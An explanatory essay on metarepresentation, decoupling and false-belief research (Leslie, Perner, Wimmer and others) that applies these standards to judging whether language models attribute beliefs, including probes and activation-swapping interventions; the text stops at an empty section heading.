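# Metarepresentation and decoupling: how to judge whether a system attributes beliefs

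## What it means to have a belief about a belief

A metarepresentation is a representation of another representation. For example, the thought that Anna expects the bus to be late represents her expectation, which in turn represents the bus. Psychologists and philosophers use the idea to explain how people understand one another's beliefs, especially mistaken ones. A related idea, decoupling, concerns how a mind can consider what someone else believes without adopting that belief. Both ideas grew out of research on young children and apes. Researchers now also apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word of a text.

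The running example is a red cup that Anna believes is blue. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave this case to language models in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it is, as most adults would. But a system could give both answers without having a belief about Anna's belief, so it is hard to know what to conclude from them.

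### Two beliefs in one sentence

The sentence "the system believes that Anna believes the cup is blue" describes the system's belief about Anna (the outer belief) and Anna's belief about the cup (the embedded belief). Either belief can be false while the other is true. Here the cup is red but Anna thinks it is blue, so the embedded belief is false and the outer belief is true. If Anna had seen the red paint, she would be right about the cup and the system would be wrong about her.

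To attribute the embedded belief, a system has to get the believer, the attitude and the content right. The believer is Anna, and the content is that the cup is blue. The attitude is Anna's relation to that content, which here is believing it rather than pretending it, hoping for it or knowing it. Each of the three can change without the others. Ben might believe the cup is blue, Anna might pretend it is, or Anna might believe it is chipped. A system that has only stored the word "blue" next to the name "Anna" has a content and perhaps a believer, but nothing yet that marks the attitude as belief.

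"Representation" here means a state that stands for something and presents it, rightly or wrongly, as being a certain way. Anna's belief stands for the cup and presents it as blue, although the cup is red. The cup is not a representation in this sense because it doesn't stand for anything it could be right or wrong about.

Beliefs also represent things under one description and not another. In an example from Rakoczy (2015), Linda can believe that Clark Kent weighs 80 kg without believing that Superman does, if she doesn't know they are the same man. Replacing one name with another for the same thing can therefore turn a true belief report into a false one, a feature philosophers call referential opacity.

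### A chimpanzee, and what the experiment lacked

Experimental work on who attributes beliefs began when Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind". By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and attributing them helps to predict what others will do.

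Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, or lay behind a box. In one version, the box held heavy cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds, offered Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution such as stepping onto a box, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors involved the cement blocks. Because every object appeared in every scene, Premack and Woodruff could rule out simple matching of objects, but not yet the possibility that Sarah was completing a familiar sequence of actions or picking what she would have done herself.

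Hedger (2018), in *Seeing and Believing*, credits Bennett, Dennett, Harman and Pylyshyn with suggesting the experiment that became the false-belief task. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, reconstruct the reasoning behind it with an example. If A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B searching for food, A may expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what B believes. A good test therefore needs a case in which the belief differs from the facts. If Anna's cup had really been blue, anyone who knew that could have answered "blue" without thinking about Anna.

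The word "metarepresentation" comes from the same round of commentary. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, took it from Pylyshyn (1978), in *When is attribution of beliefs justified?*, and used it for the mental structure he thought lay behind both pretend play and the understanding of other minds. The psychologist Josef Perner later reserved the word for a more demanding ability, representing a representation *as* a representation, which is its strict sense. The idea is much older. Sperber (2000), in *Introduction*, finds it in the seventeenth-century *Port-Royal Logic*, which distinguishes ideas of things from ideas of signs.

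Sperber also sorts metarepresentations by whether each of the two representations is mental or public. A person can think that Anna believes the cup is blue, think that she said so, or say either of these things aloud. A language model that prints "Anna believes the cup is blue" has produced a public representation of a mental one. The sentence alone does not show whether anything inside the model corresponds to the *thought* that Anna believes it.

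### The moved chocolate and the Smarties tube

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the commentators' suggestion into an experiment for children. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green box. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the blue box, but a child who considers only where the chocolate is now will point to the green one.

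Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives the results for two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains only a little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases. Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories by having the character try either to trick a rival or to help a friend. Of the children who had answered correctly, 85% also worked out that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, so his lie would lead the rival straight to the prize. This result is harder to dismiss than pointing correctly once, because the children had to use the belief they had attributed to the character to work out what he would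 do next.

Most later studies use a simpler version from 1985, in which Sally leaves a chocolate in a basket and Anne moves it to a box. Four-year-olds tend to pass it and younger children tend to fail.

*Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) introduced the other classic task, which uses a tube of Smarties, the British chocolate sweets, instead of a story. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes the procedure. The experimenter shows the child the closed tube and asks what is in it, and the child answers "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to show that it contains pencils, then puts them back and closes the lid. The experimenter then asks, "What did you think was in here when I first showed you the tube?" About 70% of three-year-olds reply "pencils". In another form of the task, the experimenter asks what someone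 who has not looked inside will think is in the tube.

Perner and his co-authors tested whether the children failed because they had lost track of the facts, did not know what such a tube normally holds, or misunderstood the question. The younger three-year-olds still had trouble when the experimenters dealt with these problems, and the researchers concluded that such children cannot yet give one proposition two conflicting truth values. Barreau and Morton proposed instead that seeing the pencils overwrites the earlier thought before the child has stored it in memory. To test this, they emptied the tube into a bag while the child watched, keeping the contents hidden, put the tube away, and only then revealed what was in the bag. The children now did better at recalling what they had thought was in the tube. Barreau and Morton also describe earlier experiments in which 86% of children answered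 correctly after they "posted" a picture of Smarties through a slot before seeing the pencils.

A three-year-old's failure on the false-belief task is weak evidence that the child lacks the concept of belief because, as Bloom and German argue, the task also requires memory, attention and an understanding of exactly what the question means. They considered success much stronger evidence, and wrote that a chimpanzee or a two-year-old who passed "would be big news", although success has its own weakness as evidence.

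### A right answer without the concept of belief

Suppose a creature has no concept of belief but has learned that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Maxi last saw the chocolate in the blue box, so the creature predicts that he will look there. The prediction is correct, but nothing in the rule represents Maxi as taking the chocolate to be anywhere. The rule only links a past scene to a future movement. It doesn't need "saw" to refer to a mental state, because we could replace "where they last saw it" with "where the thing was when their eyes were last turned to it", which we could check on video. A similar rule for Anna, "name the colour the cup had when Anna last faced it", gives "blue".

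The two ways of predicting give different answers if Maxi can learn the truth by another route. Suppose his sister calls through the window that the chocolate is now in the green box. The rule still predicts the blue box, while anyone thinking about what Maxi believes will predict the green one. But adding a second rule, about people who hear where a thing is, corrects the prediction, and it seems a similar rule could be added for any further test. Hedger credits the psychologist Daniel Povinelli with the argument that no experiment could ever distinguish rules about behaviour from an understanding of mental states. Hedger disagrees, citing findings that many four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief tasks but fail matching tasks in which the character's belief is *true*. A child reasoning about beliefs should find the true-belief version at least as easy. If the pattern is sound, many children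 who pass the standard task do so using something simpler than the concept of belief.

Language models have had ample opportunity to learn rules of this kind, since they train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, turned the moved-object task into short written passages. Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, someone moves it to a basket, and the model has to complete "Sean thinks the book is in the". In a matching passage, Sean stays and watches the move, so the answer should be "basket". The passages also vary which place is mentioned first and which last, so a model can't succeed just by repeating the most recent one. GPT-3, an OpenAI model now long out of date, preferred the right place 74.5% of the time. More recently, Steele and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made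 no errors on a related task about who had seen what. Scores like these don't rule out the possibility that the models are following learned rules rather than attributing beliefs.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Researchers have another source of evidence when they study a language model, because they can read and alter what goes on inside it. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute how likely each possible next token is. If the model keeps any record of what Anna believes, that record must be in the activations.

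One way to look for a representation of someone's belief inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's activations. A researcher collects many short stories, some in which Anna believes the cup is blue and others in which she believes it is red, and saves the activations *a* from one chosen place in the model. The probe is often just a weighted sum, *s* = *w*·*a* + *b*, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until *s* is positive for the "blue" stories and negative for the "red" ones. If the probe then sorts new stories correctly, the information is present at that place, provided the new stories are built to rule out simpler cues, such as which colour word comes first. Even then, the result does not show that the model uses the information.

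An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses particular information in its activations. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) defines it as running a model on two paired inputs and replacing some of its activations on one input with those from the other. In a small example from Steele and colleagues, the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and is about to answer "blue". The researchers replace only a small part of its activations with those from a second run, in which the colour was red, and the answer changes to "red". That part therefore controls which colour the model gives, but the change alone does not show whether anything marks the colour as Anna's *belief*.

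Swaps can also show what kind of information a state carries. Prakash and colleagues gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters a story in which the right answer about a character's belief was "coffee", and copied in activations from another story in which it was "tea". When they copied from the late layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 trials. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it tended to answer "beer", the other drink in the original story. The middle layers apparently held a pointer, something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model had not yet resolved to a particular drink. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that a search for a slice that flips the answer may find one that works under the swap but doesn't play that role when the model runs normally, so, among other checks, they compare their results with swaps of random slices.

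### The judge's steps

Anyone judging whether a child, an animal or a language model has beliefs about beliefs needs to decide what would count as such a belief before looking at the scores.

1. Choose a standard. Leslie's requires a content set apart from the system's own picture of the world and tied to a believer. Perner's requires an understanding that a belief represents the world and can misrepresent it. There are weaker standards too, which let more systems through.
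2. Test whether the system keeps the attributed content apart from reality. While it attributes "blue" to Anna, does it go on treating the cup as red?
3. Test whether it tells belief apart from pictures, signs and pretence. An old photograph may show the cup as blue too, but the photograph is not making a mistake about today's cup.
4. Test whether it tracks beliefs under the believer's own description. If the cup is Ben's birthday present and Anna does not know this, it would be wrong to report that Anna believes Ben's present is blue.
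5. Test whether the attributing state is itself a belief. The system may hold a view about Anna that guides what it does and changes with the evidence, or it may only produce the right phrase on cue.

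## Leslie's standard: content set apart from the system's own picture of the world

Leslie's standard came from his explanation of toddlers' pretend play. Children start to pretend at about eighteen to twenty-four months, when they drink from empty cups and talk into bananas as if they were telephones. The psychologist Alan Leslie found this odd, because children who are still learning what cups and telephones are would seem to need accuracy above all. Yet pretending doesn't confuse them about either. He explained this with a mental structure that keeps pretended contents apart from the child's knowledge of the world, and he argued that the same structure later lets the child think about false beliefs.

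Leslie used "pretence" narrowly. Someone who jumps up because they think they see a spider acts as if a spider were there, but isn't pretending. A pretender perceives the real situation correctly and departs from it on purpose. A child who pushes a toy car along while making engine noises may not be pretending either, since the child may simply have learned that people do this with toy cars. Leslie counted play as pretence only if there was reason to think that the child had made one object stand in for another, given something a property it lacked, or imagined an object that wasn't there.

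### Representational abuse

In Leslie's terms, a primary representation is a state by which a system represents the world directly and literally. Seeing that a cup is empty produces one, and so does remembering that cups hold drinks. Leslie asked what would happen if children had only primary representations to pretend with.

Suppose a child has a mental symbol, CUP, linked to the sight of cups, and uses it to tell cups from shells. If she pretends that a shell is a cup by linking CUP to the sight of the shell, nothing distinguishes the new link from the old one, and CUP now means "cup or shell". As she keeps playing, her symbols distinguish less and less. Soon she can't repeat the game, because she takes the shell to be a cup. Leslie called this problem representational abuse.

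Without a way to keep pretence separate from fact, a child who pretends that an empty cup contains tea would have to store "this empty cup contains tea" as a plain fact. "Empty" would then apply to cups with tea in them, and she could no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing inside. Imaginary objects raise a further difficulty. If she pretends there is a spoon, the symbol SPOON has nothing in the room to link to.

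Other people's pretence poses the same threat. Children learn what telephones are partly by watching people talk into them. A child who saw her mother talk into a banana, and recorded this as she would a real phone call, would learn something false about bananas or about her mother. Leslie concluded that a single mechanism must protect the child both when she pretends and when she watches others pretend, which would explain why children start to pretend and to understand other people's pretence at about the same age.

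Any system that attributes false beliefs faces the same problem. If it records Anna's view of the cup by adding "the cup is blue" to its own beliefs, it either loses the fact that the cup is red or contradicts itself.

### Three kinds of pretence, three properties of belief reports

Leslie noticed that each kind of pretence disturbs a different relation between words and the world, and that belief reports disturb the same three.

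| Kind of pretence | Relation disturbed | Matching property of belief reports |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted object: a shell is a cup | Reference: "cup" applies to a shell | Opaque reference: in 1987, Sarah-Jane could believe that the prime minister lived at No. 10 without believing that Mrs Thatcher did |
| Pretend property: a doll's clean face is dirty | Truth: "dirty" applies to a clean face | No entailed truth: John can believe that the cat is white whatever colour it is |
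| Imaginary object: there is a spoon here | Existence: "spoon" has nothing to apply to | No entailed existence: Jacqueline can believe that the king of France is bald although France has no king |

Leslie did not think it was a coincidence that pretend play and talk about mental states share these properties. If one kind of internal representation underlies both, both would inherit its properties.

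The match is close for truth and existence but looser for reference. In both Sarah-Jane's case and the child's pretence, a word doesn't refer in its ordinary way. But Sarah-Jane's case depends on two names for one person, whereas the child applies the name of one thing to another. A child's ability to pretend that a shell is a cup therefore doesn't show that she can keep track of the names under which *someone else* thinks of a thing.

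### Copying, quoting and anchoring

Leslie proposed that the mind copies a primary representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. A journalist who writes that John said "The king of France is bald" has not claimed that anyone is bald. In the same way, the copy loses its usual effects on what the child concludes and does, while the original keeps them. This separation is called decoupling. The child can change the copy from "this is a banana" to "this banana is a telephone", which would be nonsense as a primary representation, and still know that she is holding a banana.

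Only two things have to be added to the child's ordinary mental code: the quotation marks themselves and a symbol, PRETEND, for the relation between a person and a quoted content. Leslie wrote the whole structure as a relation with three terms:

PRETEND(agent, "content", primary expression)

The agent can be the child herself or someone else, such as her mother. The primary expression is needed because a quoted content no longer refers to anything by itself, so the mind has to tie it to some part of the real situation. Leslie called this anchoring, and it makes the pretence about *this* banana rather than bananas in general. For the tea, the structure is PRETEND(I, "it contains tea", this empty cup). The words "empty cup" pick out the object, and "it contains tea" is what the child pretends about it, so she is not pretending that the cup is both empty and full.

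Leslie's mechanism, the decoupler, has three parts. When the child sees the cup, she forms the primary representation that it is empty. The *expression raiser* copies this representation into quotation marks and leaves the original in place. The *manipulator* adds information from memory to the copy, in this case that cups can contain tea, and builds I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea". The *interpreter* then anchors the result to the cup in view, and the child can act on it. If the game starts from a memory instead, say of a birthday party, there may be nothing in view that matches "birthday cake", and she may have to look for a prop.

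Now she turns the cup over. She knows from experience that liquid pours out of an upturned container and wets whatever is underneath. The interpreter passes this rule to the manipulator, which applies it to the quoted content and gets "the tea pours out" and, on another cycle, "the table is wet". These conclusions stay inside the quotation marks, so she does not believe that the table is really wet. In general, a conclusion is primary or decoupled according to the content it is drawn from. This means children don't need to learn a second set of facts about how pretend liquids behave.

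Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, added a point about contradiction that is useful for testing. "The empty cup is full" is contradictory, but "I pretend the empty cup is full" is not. "I pretend the cup is both empty and full" is contradictory again. Leslie proposed that the mind checks for contradictions within the pretended content and within what lies outside it, but never between the two. By the same reasoning, a system should find no conflict between "the cup is red" and "Anna believes the cup is blue", but it should find one in "Anna believes the cup is blue all over and red all over". A system that stopped checking whenever Anna's name came up would get only the first case right.

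### A tea party for two-year-olds

To test whether young children reason inside a pretence, Leslie held a pretend birthday party for ten children aged between 26 and 36 months. Each child pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked which cup was full and which was empty. Both cups had been empty throughout, but all ten children gave the answer that was correct within the pretence. The probability of all ten doing so by guessing is about one in a thousand.

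Other parts of the party tested longer chains of events. The experimenter took off a toy lamb's imaginary clothes, put them in a pile, and bathed the lamb in a space between four toy bricks. When the experimenter dipped a cup into this "bath" and asked what was in it, nine of the ten children gave a fitting answer, such as "water". The experimenter asked nine children to dress the lamb again, and all nine reached or pointed to the bare patch of table where the pile of clothes was supposed to be.

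The children were therefore drawing on what they knew about real liquids and real clothes, and they kept track of which object each part of the story concerned. The upturned cup also shows that what a child pretends can be true, so decoupling can't be just a way of storing falsehoods. The child pretends that an empty cup is empty, which makes sense only because she was pretending a moment earlier that it was full.

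The same is true of belief. If Anna has seen that the cup is red, a system that attributes beliefs should record "it is red" as her view as well as holding it as its own. Otherwise, if somebody repaints the cup after she leaves the room, the system will have no record of what she thinks.

The party doesn't establish that the children thought of the experimenter as *pretending*. They might have followed the story without thinking about the experimenter's state of mind. Leslie's critics later focused on this possibility.

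### The attitude as a separate part

In Leslie's notation, the quotation marks decouple the content, and PRETEND specifies the agent's attitude to that content. The same marks can therefore be used with other attitudes. With BELIEVE in place of PRETEND, the child can represent her mother as mistaking the banana for a telephone. Leslie grouped SEE and KNOW apart from PRETEND and BELIEVE because they don't need the marks. If someone *saw* the king of France yesterday, for example, there must be a king of France.

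By 1994 Leslie was calling the complete structure an M-representation, partly to distinguish it from what Perner, who objected to his use of the term, meant by "metarepresentation". It has four parts:

- an agent (Anna)
- an attitude (believing)
- an anchor, which is some part of the real situation (the cup on the table)
- a decoupled content ("it is blue")

Leslie insisted that the link between agent and content had to be an attitude, not just an association. He pointed out that people associate can-openers with kitchens but don't conclude that can-openers believe anything about kitchens.

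Leslie (2002), in *Pretense and Representation Revisited*, explained why decoupling is not enough even for pretending. People plausibly also decouple contents when they reason about hypothetical cases. Someone working out what would follow if the cup were blue sets that content apart from their own beliefs without attributing it to anybody. To attribute a belief, a system needs the concept of believing as part of what it represents. *Having* a belief depends only on how a system processes a representation, so a monkey can believe that there is fruit in a tree without having the concept of belief.

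Leslie looked to autism for evidence that decoupling is a distinct ability. Autistic children seldom pretend. If the cause is a problem with decoupling, they should also have trouble understanding false beliefs, but no special trouble judging what other people can see. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith gave a false-belief task to autistic children with an average age of twelve, and 80% of them failed. By comparison, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds passed, as did 86% of a group of children with Down's syndrome, whose average IQ was lower than that of the autistic group. Another researcher had found that autistic children did as well as expected for their mental age on tasks about lines of sight. These results fit Leslie's prediction. But a fifth of the autistic children passed the false-belief task, and differences between groups can't show which part of the mechanism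 is responsible.

Leslie named the system that builds M-representations the theory of mind mechanism, or ToMM. He thought it was innate, specialised for understanding agents, and fast enough to keep up with a conversation. These are claims about how humans come to have M-representations, so a judge can set them aside when deciding whether some other system has M-representations.

### Why success on false belief comes two years later

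If two-year-olds already have the right structure, it is puzzling that they fail false-belief tasks until they are about four. Leslie argued in 1987 that understanding false belief requires much harder inferences than understanding pretence does. A mother pretending that a banana is a telephone exaggerates her movements and may even announce "This is a telephone!", but nobody announces their own false belief. To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, a child has to work out which events he saw, what he believes as a result, and what that belief will lead him to do.

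Leslie supported this with the Smarties experiment by Perner, Leekam and Wimmer. Most of the three-year-olds could report their own earlier mistake about the tube, but nearly half said that a friend who saw the closed tube would think there was a pencil inside. Leslie inferred that three-year-olds can represent a false belief but have trouble working out how one arises. This evidence is not very secure, because in the version that Barreau and Morton describe, most three-year-olds get their own earlier belief wrong too.

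Leslie also suspected that three-year-olds have a deeper difficulty. They understand that a person can eat a banana but not the thought of one, though they may not yet understand that something as insubstantial as a thought has causes and effects in the physical world.

In 1994 he gave a more specific explanation. Beliefs are usually true, so it makes sense to assume by default that other people believe what is true. In a false-belief task, the child has to suppress this assumption and pick out the right alternative from memory. Leslie and his colleague Daniel Roth attributed both tasks to a *selection processor*, a general ability that isn't specific to thinking about minds and that improves gradually during the preschool years. On this account, a three-year-old has the concept of belief but tends to give the default answer.

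If that is right, children should pass at a younger age when a task helps them with suppression and selection, and on some such tasks they do. Siegal and Beattie changed the question from "Where will Sally look for her marble?" to "Where will Sally look for her marble *first*?" and three-year-olds did much better. To test whether "first" simply made the children point to the first place the marble had been, Surian and Leslie repeated the task and added a version in which Sally watches the marble being moved. With "first" in the question, 83% of three-year-olds correctly pointed to the old place when Sally had not seen the move, and 88% correctly pointed to the new place when she had. A child who was only reacting to the word would have pointed to the old place in both versions.

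Surian and Leslie also tried a story in which Sally's request is ambiguous unless the child considers what she believes. Sally leaves three sharp pencils and a broken one. While she is out, Ann sharpens the broken pencil and breaks the other three. Sally then calls from the next room for her favourite pencil, which she says is broken. She must mean the one that is now sharp, and 48% of three-year-olds chose it. About 20% did so when Sally had watched Ann.

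These studies make it hard to maintain that three-year-olds have no concept of belief, although half of the children still chose wrongly in the pencil story. They provide much less evidence about two-year-olds, so the step from pretending at two to understanding belief at three depends on Leslie's argument that both use the same structure. A system that fails a standard task may likewise have the right structure but be unable to override a default, so it should also get a version that makes the override easier. That version needs a control like the one in which Sally watches, because otherwise a system may pass by using a shortcut.

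### Pretence without metarepresentation?

The philosophers Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, accepted that pretenders must keep what they pretend separate from what they believe, but thought pretenders could do this without representing anyone as pretending. They proposed that the mind has a "Possible World Box", a store of representations that it treats neither as beliefs nor as desires. A pretence begins when a premise such as "this is a telephone" goes into the box. The mind adds what it already believes, removes whatever conflicts with the premise, and draws further conclusions. It does this with the same machinery it uses to revise its beliefs after surprising news. The pretender then acts on a real desire to behave roughly as someone would in the world the box describes.

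This process does not require the child to think about pretending. Nichols and Stich argued that even in shared play, where the child has to make sense of what her mother is doing, she only needs to see her mother as behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. This describes the mother's behaviour without mentioning any state of mind.

Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, replied that this description covers behaviour that isn't pretence and leaves out ordinary pretence. It fits a mother who bites into a candle because she has mistaken it for an apple, so a child who relied on it would think she was pretending. It even fits a mother who is drawing with charcoal, because she is behaving as she would if the charcoal were a crayon. But it doesn't fit a child who pretends that a pencil is a car by pushing it along and saying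 "vroom", because nobody pushes a real car across a table or makes engine noises for it. The smiles and exaggerated gestures that mark pretence make the behaviour even less like what would be appropriate if the pretence were true.

They also objected that decoupling alone doesn't prevent the child from drawing wrong conclusions from pretense. Keeping "the banana is a telephone" in a separate box stops her from believing it, but she could still conclude that people should treat bananas as telephones, just as she might learn from watching someone draw that charcoal is for drawing. To avoid that conclusion, she has to understand that her mother is only pretending, and in Leslie's account the attitude provides that understanding.

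Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, conceded that these objections defeat the original description. They also noted that the two sides had never disagreed about keeping contents apart, since Leslie's quotation marks and a separate box are two notations for the same thing. They suggested instead that pretending is a kind of game in which the player produces events that noticeably resemble imagined ones. The child recognizes the game from smiles and odd tones of voice, then tries out premises in her own Possible World Box until one matches what she sees. This account easily covers saying "vroom" while pushing a pencil, and it still doesn't require the child to have a concept of a mental state.

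Stich and Tarzia then applied the criticism to Leslie's own account. A mother who picks up a banana might say "Hello, Daddy" into it, point it and say "Bang!", or drive it across the table. They argued that a child can't work out from the concept PRETEND alone which of these actions goes with "telephone", and that Leslie never explained how the child does work it out. They also doubted that pretending is a mental state. Leslie had relied on the similar form of sentences about pretending and sentences about believing, but sentences about what people *say* or *write* have that form too.

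Neither account is complete. Leslie's relies on systems he doesn't describe for much of how children recognise pretence. The game account requires the child to be able to tell that someone is playing, and Friedman and Leslie had already warned that an idea such as "non-serious" might turn out to be the concept of pretending under another name. So it is still uncertain whether two-year-olds who pretend have M-representations.

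That uncertainty does not weaken the standard for attributing belief. A Possible World Box can hold "the cup is blue" and everything that follows from it, but nothing in the box marks this as Anna's view. A system can also use "behaving as would be appropriate if the cup were blue" as a rule, like "people look where they last saw a thing", to predict what a mistaken person will do without attributing a belief to them.

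### A checklist for any system

Leslie's standard is less demanding than it may sound. Friedman and Leslie say explicitly that a child can represent someone as pretending without knowing that pretending is a mental state, and without any theory of how minds represent things. The standard also doesn't require anything inside the system that looks like quotation marks, as long as some difference in how the system uses a content does the same job. With Anna's cup as the example, the requirements are these:

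1. The system keeps its own view of the cup while it attributes another to Anna, and it can still tell blue things from red ones afterwards.
2. It reasons from the attributed content, and the conclusions remain attributed. If only blue cups are safe in the dishwasher, it concludes that Anna will think this one is safe, but it does not put the cup in.
3. It finds contradictions inside Anna's view, but does not treat a difference between her view and its own as a contradiction.
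4. It ties the content to a particular thing. Anna's mistake concerns this cup, so the system does not expect her to be wrong about the one beside it.
5. It ties the content to a particular agent. If Ben alone finds out that the cup is red, the system changes what it attributes to Ben and leaves Anna's belief as it was.
6. It represents the attitude separately from the content, and the attitude affects what it predicts. If Anna *believes* the cup is blue, she will say "blue" when someone seriously asks its colour. If she is only *pretending* that it is blue, she will say "red".

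## Perner's standard: understanding that a belief can misrepresent

Josef Perner argued that to have the idea of a belief, a child must understand that a belief represents the real situation and can misrepresent it. He accepted that a pretending child must keep what she pretends apart from what she takes to be real, but denied that this gives her the idea of a belief. Perner (1991), in *Understanding the Representational Mind*, dated the understanding of beliefs as representations to about the age of four. In his account, children of that age also begin to understand how pictures and language represent things, and to distinguish how a thing looks from what it is.

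### One model, several models, models of models

Perner divided the child's progress into three levels. *What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege?* (Counihan, 2002) gives an age for each. From birth, a child has a single model of the world. From about fifteen to eighteen months, she can hold several models at once, so she can think about the past, the future and situations that aren't real. At around four, she can also model a model, that is, represent a representation *as* a representation. Perner used the word "metarepresentation" only for this last ability.

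To see what each level adds, suppose Anna saw the cup when it was blue, and someone painted it red after she left the room.

A system with a *single updated model* records that the cup is blue and replaces this with "red" when it sees the paint. It can find the cup and pick it out from others. But it no longer has a record of a blue cup to connect with Anna, so if it predicts what she will look for, it will predict a red one.

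A system with *multiple models* keeps the earlier scene as well as the present one. It can remember that the cup was blue, work out what would follow if it were green, and pretend that it is full of tea. It can also link Anna to the scene with the blue cup, which may be enough for it to answer "blue" when someone asks what she thinks. But it does not yet represent one scene as a mistake about the other.

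A system capable of *metarepresentation* also represents how Anna's belief relates to the cup on the table. Her belief is about that cup but represents it as blue, which it no longer is. According to Counihan, Perner thought that children at this level understand that mental representations can be wrong and that they have causes. The system can therefore recognize that Anna is mistaken because she left before the cup was painted.

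Perner thought that younger children see people as mentally connected to situations. This would explain why they fail the false-belief task even though they can imagine the chocolate in either box. Maxi wants his chocolate and isn't playing a game, so a younger child has no reason to connect him with any situation except the real one, where the chocolate is in the green box.

Leslie doubted the start of this sequence because he thought infants in their first year probably can relate the past to the present. Even if the ages are wrong, the levels can still help someone judge a system, because they describe what it can do, regardless of how it came to do it.

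### Why an imagined blue cup is not enough

The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they present it differently. Perner applied this distinction to mental states. Anna's belief refers to the cup on the table and presents it as blue. Her mistake depends on both, because the same belief about another cup might well be true, and knowing only which cup she is thinking about doesn't tell us what she gets wrong.

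Anna is mistaken only if the cup she thinks is blue is the same cup that is red. A second, imagined situation containing a blue cup doesn't capture her mistake. The cup in that situation really is blue, so a person connected with it has made no error.

Counihan compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's distinction between two kinds of picture. A childhood photograph of Winston Churchill represents him as an infant because he was one when someone took it, but a political cartoon can represent the adult Churchill as a bulldog. An old photograph of Anna's cup is like the childhood photograph, since it shows the cup as it used to be. Her belief is more like the cartoon, because it represents the present cup as something it isn't. The comparison is imperfect because the cartoonist doesn't think Churchill is a dog, whereas Anna wrongly thinks the cup is blue.

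In later work that Counihan quotes, Perner described believing as a relation between a believer, a proposition and the world against which we should evaluate that proposition. Anna's belief that the cup is blue is false because we should evaluate it against the actual world. If she and Ben are pretending that the cup is blue, we should evaluate the same proposition against the world of their game, where it is true.

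Perner didn't count a simple label as metarepresentation. A system could store "the cup is blue", attach Anna's name to it and mark it "false". He called marks of this kind "metarepresentational comments". The mark only records that the stored situation isn't the real one, and a system could put the same mark on a game in which nobody is mistaken. If Anna believed the cup was blue, she should be surprised and change her mind when she looks at it again, but if she was pretending, she can carry on. A system that has only paired her name with a blue cup has no basis for predicting which reaction she will have.

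*The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (Perner, 1994) made a similar objection to the idea that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. The philosopher Robert Gordon had suggested that announcing a "Smith simulation" and then saying "Dewey won the election" is a way of saying that Smith believes Dewey won. Perner pointed out that someone could do exactly the same thing to say that Smith was only pretending Dewey had won. The person imagining has to decide beforehand whether they are simulating a belief or a pretence, so they must already know how the two differ.

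The same objection applies to Nichols and Stich's Possible World Box. Leslie would agree that keeping a content separate is not enough. He thinks the concept of believing turns that content into an attributed belief, while Perner thinks an understanding of representation does.

### What a two-year-old makes of her mother's game

Perner thought that a two-year-old who watches her mother talk into a banana needs only multiple models, one in which the object is a banana and another in which it is a telephone. Leslie reports that Perner first said the child simply associates her mother with the telephone model, and later sometimes said she sees her mother as acting as if the banana were a telephone. On either description, the child can enjoy the game without understanding misrepresentation, because a pretender isn't trying to be right about the banana.

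Leslie's example of can-openers and kitchens counts against mere association. He also argued that the ability to keep models of different times doesn't explain pretence. A cup can be blue on Monday and red on Tuesday without conflict. But the mother is pretending that this banana is a telephone now, just as Anna is wrong about the colour the cup has now.

Leslie's next objection concerned causes. A real telephone can make someone pick it up and speak, but an imaginary one can't make anyone do anything. A child who thinks her mother is acting as if there were a telephone therefore still needs some idea of why her mother would do that. Leslie thought the child could explain it only by attributing an attitude to her mother. This argument assumes that two-year-olds look for a cause of their mother's behaviour, but a child who simply recognises a familiar sort of game might not look for one.

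Leslie also argued that Perner was treating pretence and belief unequally. When Maxi goes to the blue box, he acts as if the chocolate were there. If two-year-olds understand pretence only as acting as if something were so, four-year-olds might understand false belief in the same way, and their age alone is no reason to credit them with more. This objection seems right. To defend treating the two cases differently, Perner needed evidence that at about four, children begin to treat people who are mistaken differently from people who are pretending.

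### Prelief and the empty rabbit cage

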